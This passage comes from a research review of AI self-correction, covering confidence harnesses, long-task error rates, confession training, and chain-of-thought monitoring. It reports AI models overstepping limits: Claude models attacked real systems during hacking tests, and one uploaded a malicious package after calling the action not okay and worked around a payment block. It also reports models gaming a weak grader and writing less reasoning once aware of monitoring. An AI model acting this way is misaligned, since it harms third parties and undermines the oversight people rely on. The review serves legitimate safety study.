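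*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) goes further and removes the suspect text. When it detects a sudden reversal in the direction of the activations, it rolls the model back to an earlier point and steers it as it continues. In a test of all 32 layers, errors were easiest to detect at layer 14, but task accuracy peaked at a different layer, so the best layer for detecting an error may not be the best one for correcting it.

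### Making models act on their confidence

A model's stated confidence is a cruder signal than a probe, but anyone can ask for it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models were generally more accurate when their stated confidence was higher. The models did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low, so in Nelson and Narens's terms, they had some monitoring but did not use it for control.

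Cao and colleagues supplied the control with a harness, a program that runs the model and decides what it does next. The harness works as follows:

1. Before solving a problem, the model rates how likely it is to know how to solve it.
2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A small classifier, trained on the model's ratings for 100 other problems, decides whether to accept the answer or try again.
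4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning.
5. If there have been several attempts, a final call selects one of the answers without seeing the ratings.

The method raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 problems from 48.3% to 56.9%. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on expert-level questions, from 74.3% to 84.3% on programming, and from 36.1% to 41.1% on problems with images. The model made 2.4 attempts per problem on average, and the cost rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Self-Refine reached 52.4%. Making four independent attempts at every problem and having a model choose among them reached 53.7% and cost $1.42.

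The harness has the model solve the problem again instead of repairing the faulty solution, which keeps the old mistake out of the input. In a smaller test on 100 problems, accuracy was 40% when the model was shown its full earlier reasoning and 47% with the normal harness. This is consistent with early mistakes anchoring later attempts, but the sample is too small to be sure.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the confidence ratings. In the same small test, retrying problems at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. The harness scored 47.0%, with a confidence interval of 37 to 57%, so the test can't distinguish the two. The comparison with four independent attempts is more favourable to the harness and used all 1,859 problems, but the harness also had the advantage of showing the model its earlier answers and doubts.

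This method may suit few models. Cao and colleagues tested whether nine models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones and matched each model's actual accuracy, and only Sonnet 4.6 passed every check. Even its ratings were of little use for choosing among attempts at the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, they typically varied by only 0.05 among those attempts, compared with 0.27 across problems. Yuan and colleagues' probe had also failed at this kind of choice.

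The gains came almost entirely from problems where Sonnet had low or moderate confidence in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16 to 42% at low confidence and from 36 to 55% at moderate confidence, but fell from 67 to 64% at high confidence. About a third of the high-confidence first answers were wrong, and the harness usually accepted them.

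## Noticing and recovering during long tasks, 2025 to 2026

A model working as an agent may take hundreds or thousands of steps before anyone checks the result. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability $e$ and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this is about 37%. If the model recovers from a share $r$ of its mistakes, only the rest count against it, and the chance becomes

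$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

The table keeps the error rate at 0.1% and varies only the share of mistakes recovered.

| Share recovered | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | about 690 steps |
| Half | 61% | about 1,390 steps |
| 90% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |
| 99% | 99% | about 69,000 steps |

Recovering from 90% of mistakes is as good as making a tenth as many, but it is difficult. Leaving silent recoveries aside, a model has to both flag a mistake and repair it, so it would need to succeed about 95% of the time at each step.

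False alarms also add up over a long task. If the model in the third row wrongly flags 1% of its correct steps and breaks 5% of those, its chance of completing 1,000 steps falls from 90% to about 55%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't make later steps more likely to fail. This is doubtful for a language model because its earlier mistakes stay in its input.

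### Earlier mistakes in the input

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the totals are 12 and then 7.

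The first experiment used seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The models might have got worse because their input was growing, or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a turn as right if the model added the correct amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

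Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that making models larger did not reduce it. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to follow a run of wrong answers with another.

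So errors were not independent in these models, and the formula overestimates their chance of success. It is hard to tell by how much. The formula already counts a task with an unrecovered mistake as failed, so the size of the overestimate depends on whether mistakes still do damage after the model has corrected them. The artificial histories didn't test this, because their wrong totals were never corrected.

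By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task over continuing the pattern of the text. Another is that the models' input no longer included their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reasoned about each turn from scratch.

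The reasoning models' traces support the second explanation, since they did not refer back to the earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem. The reasoning models therefore seem to have avoided self-conditioning by ignoring the mistakes, without having to detect them. Ignoring a mistake works for a sum, but an agent that has deleted the wrong file has to deal with the consequences. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of agents.

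A further experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 left about one error uncorrected in every 10,000 additions. Only the total was checked, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 made very few errors or corrected most of them in its reasoning.

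### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of success against human completion time and finds where it crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works on them, since a model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

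METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system than solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which do not count as a 1,000-hour task. In debugging, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried, and recovery is a large part of the work.

Horizons have grown quickly. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. METR then added longer and harder tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report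 horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

This is the best evidence that recovery has improved in practice, but it is indirect. The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools. Horizons alone can't separate these causes. In the formula above, the 50% point is about

$$\frac{0.69}{e(1-r)}.$$

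Going from 110 minutes to 27 hours is roughly a fifteenfold increase, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. A model could achieve that increase by making a fifteenth as many mistakes, or by making just as many and recovering from 93% of them instead of none. Most of the tasks involve software, where an agent can run its code and read the error message, so much of this recovery is not intrinsic self-correction.

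METR's repeated runs also give a reason to doubt the formula. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. Many of GPT-5's failures must have come from something about the task that it could not handle, rather than from a random slip that better checking might have caught.

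### Work without a checkable answer

Models do less well on tasks that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

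Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the models to the same standard as human work. The best models in October 2026 scored 65% on average.

Hong (November 2026) reported results for six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model did any task to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability.

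On research tasks, the graders found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. These habits may be connected, since a model that prefers its own draft to better work has little reason to revise it. If so, the models' weakness in this kind of work is in detecting mistakes. They might have been able to write something better if they had detected what was wrong, though the graders' observations don't establish that.

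The contrast with METR's software results is what one would expect if models rely heavily on outside feedback to detect mistakes. A failed program produces visible errors, but models get no such signal when a research plan is dull.

### Benchmarks of self-knowledge and action

Two benchmarks from 2026 try to separate what models know about their own reliability from what they do about it, the division between monitoring and control that Nelson and Narens proposed for people. MIRROR covers 16 models from eight laboratories. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, summarise its four levels:

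- knowing how reliable one is at a single kind of task
- carrying that knowledge over to another subject
- predicting one's performance on tasks that combine several skills
- changing one's behaviour accordingly

All the models failed at the third level. Their self-knowledge often did not carry over to new subjects or change after feedback. Upreti and colleagues conclude that models may have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing what to do.

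Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 questions in six areas, such as learning rules about made-up words and ignoring distractions. In five of the areas, the model answered each question and then chose to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score is

$$P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right}),$$

which is $h - f$ in the notation of the first section. A model that keeps everything scores zero, and so does one that withdraws everything.

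Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, at 39 points, and seven other models averaged more than 20. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers, even though all its answers were correct in four of the five areas.

Cacioli interprets the habit of keeping every answer as monitoring without control. But the result would be the same if those models could not detect which answers were wrong. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept every answer and chose to bet on it, which looks more like a failure to notice the mistakes.

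Some of the scores also rest on very few mistakes, which leaves few chances to see whether the model would notice one. Sonnet's score varied from 8 points in one area to 93 in another, which Cacioli presents as the most dramatic example of a model's self-monitoring depending on the subject. But Sonnet made only two mistakes on the 88 questions in the area where it scored 93. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that kept everything, made about 14 mistakes in the four areas that Cacioli scored by accuracy.

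The sixth area tested whether models act on doubt before answering. They could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli describes as monitoring without regulating. Across the 20 models, the tendency to answer directly correlated only weakly with the ability to withdraw wrong answers afterwards (0.17, confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57).

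Answering directly was close to the best policy for Sonnet, though. Even a hint that guarantees a right answer raises the expected score only when the chance of being right without it is below 50%, and Sonnet was right about nine times in ten. Taking hints on exactly the questions it would have got wrong would have raised its score from 0.910 to only about 0.95. This part of the battery is therefore weak evidence that Sonnet failed to use the information it had.

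### What Claude models noticed during security incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Their mistakes were about the situation rather than a calculation, but each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the models time to notice the mistakes and stop.

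Anthropic had first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as was repeatedly stated in their reasoning traces. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

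For the September assessment, researchers also reran the models from chosen points in the original transcripts. In some reruns, they edited the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. This helps show whether a model missed a problem, noticed it but misjudged it, or noticed it and carried on.

Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to failing to notice its mistake. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. It almost never questioned this assumption or tried to check it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus went ahead much less often. So it could respond to the problem once clues pointed to it, like the models in Yang's experiments that returned to the right question after noticing they had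 drifted. Anthropic still calls its behaviour reckless, because it attacked a system it believed was real.

An internal research model noticed the problem and spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence suggested that it was, but the model concluded that it was on a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped the attack. This recovery was lucky, because in most of the reruns the model continued the attack.

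Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. According to the news site Forkast, the model wrote in its trace that the action was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then argued that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found several places where the model encountered signs that it was on the real internet and remarked that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

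When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos became more likely to mention possible harm but acted in much the same way. If it had simply misjudged its surroundings, the better evidence should have changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it noticed the problem and continued anyway, or at least that it required near-certainty before it would stop, which is a very strict criterion in signal detection terms.

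Anthropic also showed separate instances of Mythos the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier transcript. These instances were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the long transcript led it to a different reading. Anthropic attributes this to reasoning biased towards finishing the task. The difference may also have arisen because removing the transcript removed the instruction that there was no internet access. The model's later answers don't show which explanation is right, since it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see what it wrote.

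In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate doesn't measure how often they would have taken such an action in a real environment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. It covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

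Mythos 5 also worked around an obstacle in the earlier incident with the malicious package. According to Anthropic, it failed to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address, then found a free email provider that the software repository had not blocked. The model must have noticed the obstacle, but it may have mistaken a limit on what it was allowed to do for a technical problem. Recovery in a long software task usually requires getting past obstacles, so a model that has become better at this also needs to recognise when it should stop.

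## Oversight that relies on a model checking itself, 2022 to 2026

Developers use models' judgements of their own work to train the models, to help people grade them, and to monitor them in use. Detecting a mistake can be useful even when the model could not have fixed it, if a person or a separate program acts on the warning. But a model's detection rate is a poor guide to how well it will fix its own work.

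| Scheme | What the model has to do | Who acts on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique during training | Detect the fault and repair it | The model |
| Critiques for human judges | Detect the fault and explain it | A person |
| Reports after the answer | Detect the fault and admit it | A person or another program |
| Reading reasoning traces | Detect the fault in writing | A person or another program |

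### Self-critique during training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model to avoid harmful responses without asking people to label which responses were harmful. People supplied about ten written principles instead, which the researchers called a constitution. The first stage of training works much like Self-Refine, except that the revised answers become training data:

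1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful content.
2. The model reads an instruction to identify specific ways in which its response is harmful, and writes a critique.
3. It rewrites the response to remove the harmful content.
4. It repeats the critique and revision several times, with a randomly drawn principle each time.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the final revisions.

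In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. In its critique, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and in its revision it advised against it.

This stage needs both detection and repair, but the repair is much easier than in most of the reasoning experiments, because advising against hacking is an acceptable response to almost any request for help with it, while a wrong sum has only one right replacement. The choice of prompts also helped, because most of the first responses to them were harmful. In ordinary conversation, an instruction that assumes a response is harmful would cause many false alarms. Here there were few good responses to spoil, which is when the break-even condition from the first section most favours a review.

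Repeated rounds of revision made the responses progressively less harmful. Bai and colleagues also report that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it revised directly, so stating the fault seems to have helped fix it, at least in some of their models.

The second stage of training does not require the model to revise its responses. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a model judges which one better follows a principle. These judgements are used to train a preference model, whose scores are the reward in reinforcement learning. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models at least as highly as models trained on human judgements of harm.

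Bai and colleagues tested how well language models could pick the better of two responses, using 438 pairs. More capable models did so more often, and large models improved further when they reasoned in writing first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback.

A missed fault does more damage in training than in a single answer. If the judging model regularly overlooks one kind of harm, that harm will remain in the training data and the next model may learn to produce it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating supervision could also make it harder to see how decisions are made.

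### Critiques for human judges

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries for the people grading them. The graders found more flaws when they could see the critiques. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used and took slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more.

The increase in reported flaws was largest for minor flaws and missing content. Graders also reported serious flaws more often, but reports of accuracy errors rose only modestly. Graders rated answers lower when they had the model's help, which may be because they noticed real faults they would otherwise have missed, or because reading a list of criticisms made them harsher. The number of critiques isn't enough to tell which. The model had also learned from the same pool of graders, so it may have missed some of the same flaws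 they did.

In this scheme the model has to describe the flaw well enough to convince someone, but it doesn't have to repair the summary. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised poor answers with how well they criticised them, and concluded that even large models may recognise flaws that they do not describe. Suppose a model recognises 80% of flawed summaries but can describe the flaw in only half of those. A program that counts the model's warnings would catch all 80%, but a grader who relies on its written critiques would catch only 40%.

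A bare warning may still help by prompting the grader to look harder, but it was not enough for most of Luo's average students.

### Confessions

A model may detect a fault and have a reason not to report it. If training rewards answers that look good, admitting a shortcut could lower the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession, which contains three things:

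- a list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
- an assessment of whether it met each one, with evidence
- any uncertainties or difficult judgements

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. Admitting to cheating therefore raises the confession's score without lowering the answer's reward.

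In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that it should approximate the counts. It then labelled each sentence with the count the user wanted, apparently to satisfy the grader. The third sentence is labelled 12 but has 20 words in the published text. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

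OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it broke an instruction, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average rate of false negatives, which OpenAI defines as cases in which the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If so, the model would have failed to confess to about 9% of its failures if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

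Almost all of the misses came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. Confession training seems to have made the model honest about the mistakes it did detect, so the main limit is now its ability to detect them.

A further experiment supports this reading. OpenAI trained a model's answers with a weak grader that the model could fool, and used the same grader for its confessions. The answers got worse according to a stronger grader, while the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the confessions disclosed nearly all the model's failures to comply. The model had learned to exploit the grader on purpose, or at least in a way it could describe, so these failures were probably easier to detect than an honest mistake in a proof.

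The confession reward can be assigned without knowing whether the answer complied. OpenAI relies on the assumption that a true account, backed by evidence, is easier to write than a false one that would convince the grader. This is plausible when the model has taken a shortcut. But a model that has miscalculated without detecting the error can write an honest, well-supported account of why its answer is right, and the reward doesn't encourage it to check again.

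*Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that confession training could in theory make a model's answers worse, because it changes the same weights the model uses to answer. The paper instead puts an honest persona into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model answers. It describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

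### Doubt in the reasoning trace

A monitor can also read a model's reasoning trace without questioning the model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and reasoning. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the monitor's targets include ordinary mistakes, and its findings can trigger automatic safeguards or human review. However, most tests of monitoring focus on misbehaviour, so they give only indirect evidence about reasoning errors.

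OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. A related OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases that they flag by the share of good cases that they leave alone. In the notation of the first section this is

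$$h(1-f).$$

The model in the first section's example, with $h$ = 0.80 and $f$ = 0.10, would score 0.72. The paper also found that a monitor does better if it can ask the model follow-up questions.

A model's stated doubts can reveal a failure that it doesn't correct. In March 2026, OpenAI reported tests in which models were told how to write their reasoning traces. The models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instructions, then kept breaking them. Telling the models to check themselves would not have helped much, but a monitor could have caught the failure by reading the traces.

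Counting phrases that express doubt is a cruder way to detect mistakes, because models also write them after correct steps. A monitor needs to assess what the doubt is about and whether the model resolved it.

A monitor that checks a model's reasoning has to be able to follow it, which may be hard if the monitor is weaker than the model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this with 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. Small models were given progressively longer beginnings of each trace, and the researchers measured how often they then finished the problem correctly. More accurate reasoning models tended to write traces that helped the small models less (a correlation of −0.39). For example, gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked 11th for helpfulness.

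The tendency has clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Helping a small model finish a problem also differs from helping it find an error, although Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the first predicts the second in mathematics and logic. The link was weaker when checking the trace required factual knowledge.

People don't always prefer the reasoning formats they can check best. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to examine GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, using problems it had solved correctly in every format. They planted one error in each of 42 traces. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning.

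The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct traces, and people often trusted these formats without being willing to check them. In Samanta's experiments, numbered steps had helped models locate their errors, so a structure that helps a model check its work may not help a person check it. However, the study covered only nine problems with planted errors, all of them wrong calculations or false premises.

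### How much reasoning remains visible

Monitoring a trace works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called such monitoring promising but imperfect and warned that it might be fragile. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

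One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take the same student up to about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing could also make a mistake, notice it and fix it without any of those steps appearing in the trace.

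Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use. 凤凰网 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they learned they were being monitored. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which says the model's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

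OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. One is better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Researchers measure its quality by perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity could do more reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this relationship. Models are pretrained to lower perplexity, so this trend will be hard to avoid.

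Some changes to the models' architecture had a similar effect. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. This complicates its March result, in which more training after pretraining was associated with less control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model, but expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

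Further training might offset some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for writing traces that carry information about its output. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested, each of which had been deliberately trained to write less informative traces. The method also made traces and outputs more consistent, which could reduce the mismatches between trace and answer that Phan and colleagues found. But a trace can predict the answer perfectly and still omit a mistake that the model corrected along the way, so the method doesn't guarantee a record of every recovery.

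### Self-repair and escalation compared

In the first section's starting example, the model flags 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 7 of its 70 right ones. When it revises the flagged answers itself, it ends with 72.5 right answers, up from 70.

Now suppose the flagged answers go to a human reviewer, who corrects 90% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 21.6 answers and spoils about 0.4, leaving 91.3 right. The model detects errors exactly as well as before, and most of the remaining errors are the 6 it never flagged.

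| Change to the model | Right after self-repair | Right after escalation | Answers reviewed | Errors never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 91.3 | 31 | 6 |
| Repairs 10% of flagged errors, not 25% | 68.9 | 91.3 | 31 | 6 |
| Flags 40% of right answers, not 10% | 62.0 | 90.2 | 52 | 6 |
| Flags 40% of wrong answers, not 80% | 69.5 | 80.5 | 19 | 18 |

A model's weaker ability to repair mistakes doesn't affect escalation, because the model no longer does the repairs. False alarms ruin self-repair, but under escalation they mainly take up the reviewer's time. Missed errors are the serious problem for escalation, because the reviewer never sees them.

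The comparison is unfair in one respect, because only escalation gets a competent reviewer. A better baseline has the same person review 31 answers chosen at random. About 9 of those would be wrong, and accuracy would rise to only 77.3%. The other 14 points of escalation's gain come from the model's flags.

Detecting mistakes can help even when the system doesn't correct them. If it withholds the 31 flagged answers, it delivers 69, of which 63 (91%) are right. Liu and colleagues describe a medical version in which an AI system responds "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or information is missing, and passes the case to a clinician. The patient still needs an answer, so withholding only works if someone else can provide one.

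Escalation becomes less efficient as models improve. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and has the same flagging rates as before. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones, so fewer than 1 in 13 warnings is correct. The reviewer corrects about 7 wrong answers and makes about 5 right ones wrong, so 107 reviews produce a net gain of around 2. The result could be worse in practice, because someone who sees mostly false alarms may stop checking carefully. Self-repair would do more harm than good here, since the model would fix 2 answers and break nearly 50.

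The best threshold for escalation depends on what mistakes cost. Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $k$ the cost of a review and $p$ the chance that a particular answer is wrong. With this reviewer, escalation is worthwhile if

$$L\,[\,0.9p - 0.05(1-p)\,] > k.$$

If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should escalate any answer with more than about a 10.5% chance of being wrong. Applying such a rule to the model's stated confidence requires calibration, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If a model has good sensitivity, ranking its answers well, but states 99% confidence in nearly all of them, the system would escalate almost nothing, although developers could correct for that by setting the threshold from test data.

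### Shared blind spots, silent recoveries and doubt that changes nothing

A model that checks its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss only 4%, or about 1 of the 30 wrong answers in the example. But if the 6 errors the first check missed all come from one false belief, a second check by the same model will approve them again while still adding false alarms.

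This objection applies to escalation too, since a reviewer can't act on a warning they never receive. There is good evidence for it. Many of the missed confessions involved mistakes the models did not detect, and Epoch AI's graders saw models favor their own output. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which flawed reflection reinforced reasoning models' errors.

The usual reply is that a second look can use information that the first did not. Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers did this, as did gpt-oss-120b's long checks in Samanta's tests, and so does any check that runs the model's code or looks up its claims. Asking the same model "are you sure?" with the same input may add very little information.

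Silent recovery causes a different problem. When the trace contains a wrong conclusion but the final answer is right, a monitor that reads only the trace will raise a false alarm. The error in the trace may not matter to someone who only needs the answer, but it matters a great deal if the reasoning itself is the product, as in a proof or a medical explanation, or if investigators later use the trace to find out why the model acted as it did.

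A statement of doubt can also mislead a reader who takes it as a sign that the model has dealt with the problem. "Let me double-check this" looks careful even if no check follows. Lim and colleagues didn't test statements of doubt, but their participants trusted formats they were unwilling to check, which makes this effect plausible. The models that knew they were breaking OpenAI's instructions and carried on are a clear case of detection without a change in behaviour. So is Claude Mythos 5, which wrote that an action was not okay before taking it. A monitor should treat such a statement as a reason to intervene.

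o3's results on BIG-Bench Mistake and the growth in METR's time horizons support the argument that these problems will shrink as models get better at detecting and recovering from mistakes. However, better models also have more right answers to spoil. By the break-even condition, a model that is right 95% of the time, repairs half of the errors it flags, and breaks a quarter of the right answers it flags must flag wrong answers at more than 9.5 times the rate of right ones for self-repair to raise its accuracy. Its repair and breakage rates are both twice as good as those in the first section's example, but the model in that example flagged wrong answers at only 8 times the rate of right ones. General improvement is a good reason to test self-correction again, but it doesn't show that a particular model will gain from it.

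### Measurements that would justify trust

Before relying on self-correction for a particular job, a developer should test the whole process on that job, with the mix of right and wrong answers that the model normally produces. The model should have no answer key during the test, and it should run under the same prompt and stopping rule as in actual use. The developer should report the share of all answers that the model corrects and the share that it changes from right to wrong. A test on wrong answers alone can't measure how often the model changes right answers to wrong ones, and a test with planted errors will probably overstate how often it corrects its own.

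The test needs to be larger than many of those in the literature. In the starting example, the model repairs 6% of all answers and breaks 3.5%. For $n$ problems, the standard error of the net gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.035 - 0.025^2}{n}}.$$

With 100 problems, the standard error is about 3.1 points, which is larger than the expected gain of 2.5 points. The expected gain reaches twice its standard error at around 600 problems.

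Self-correction should also beat self-consistency on the same computing budget, since otherwise the simpler method is the better choice.

If a person or another program will handle the warnings, the repair rate matters less, and the developer needs $h$ and $f$ at the threshold the system will use, not just an AUROC. The developer also needs to test how often the reviewer corrects mistakes and spoils correct work, using a realistic number of false alarms. For written critiques and traces, the test should measure whether reviewers make better decisions with them rather than whether reviewers like them.

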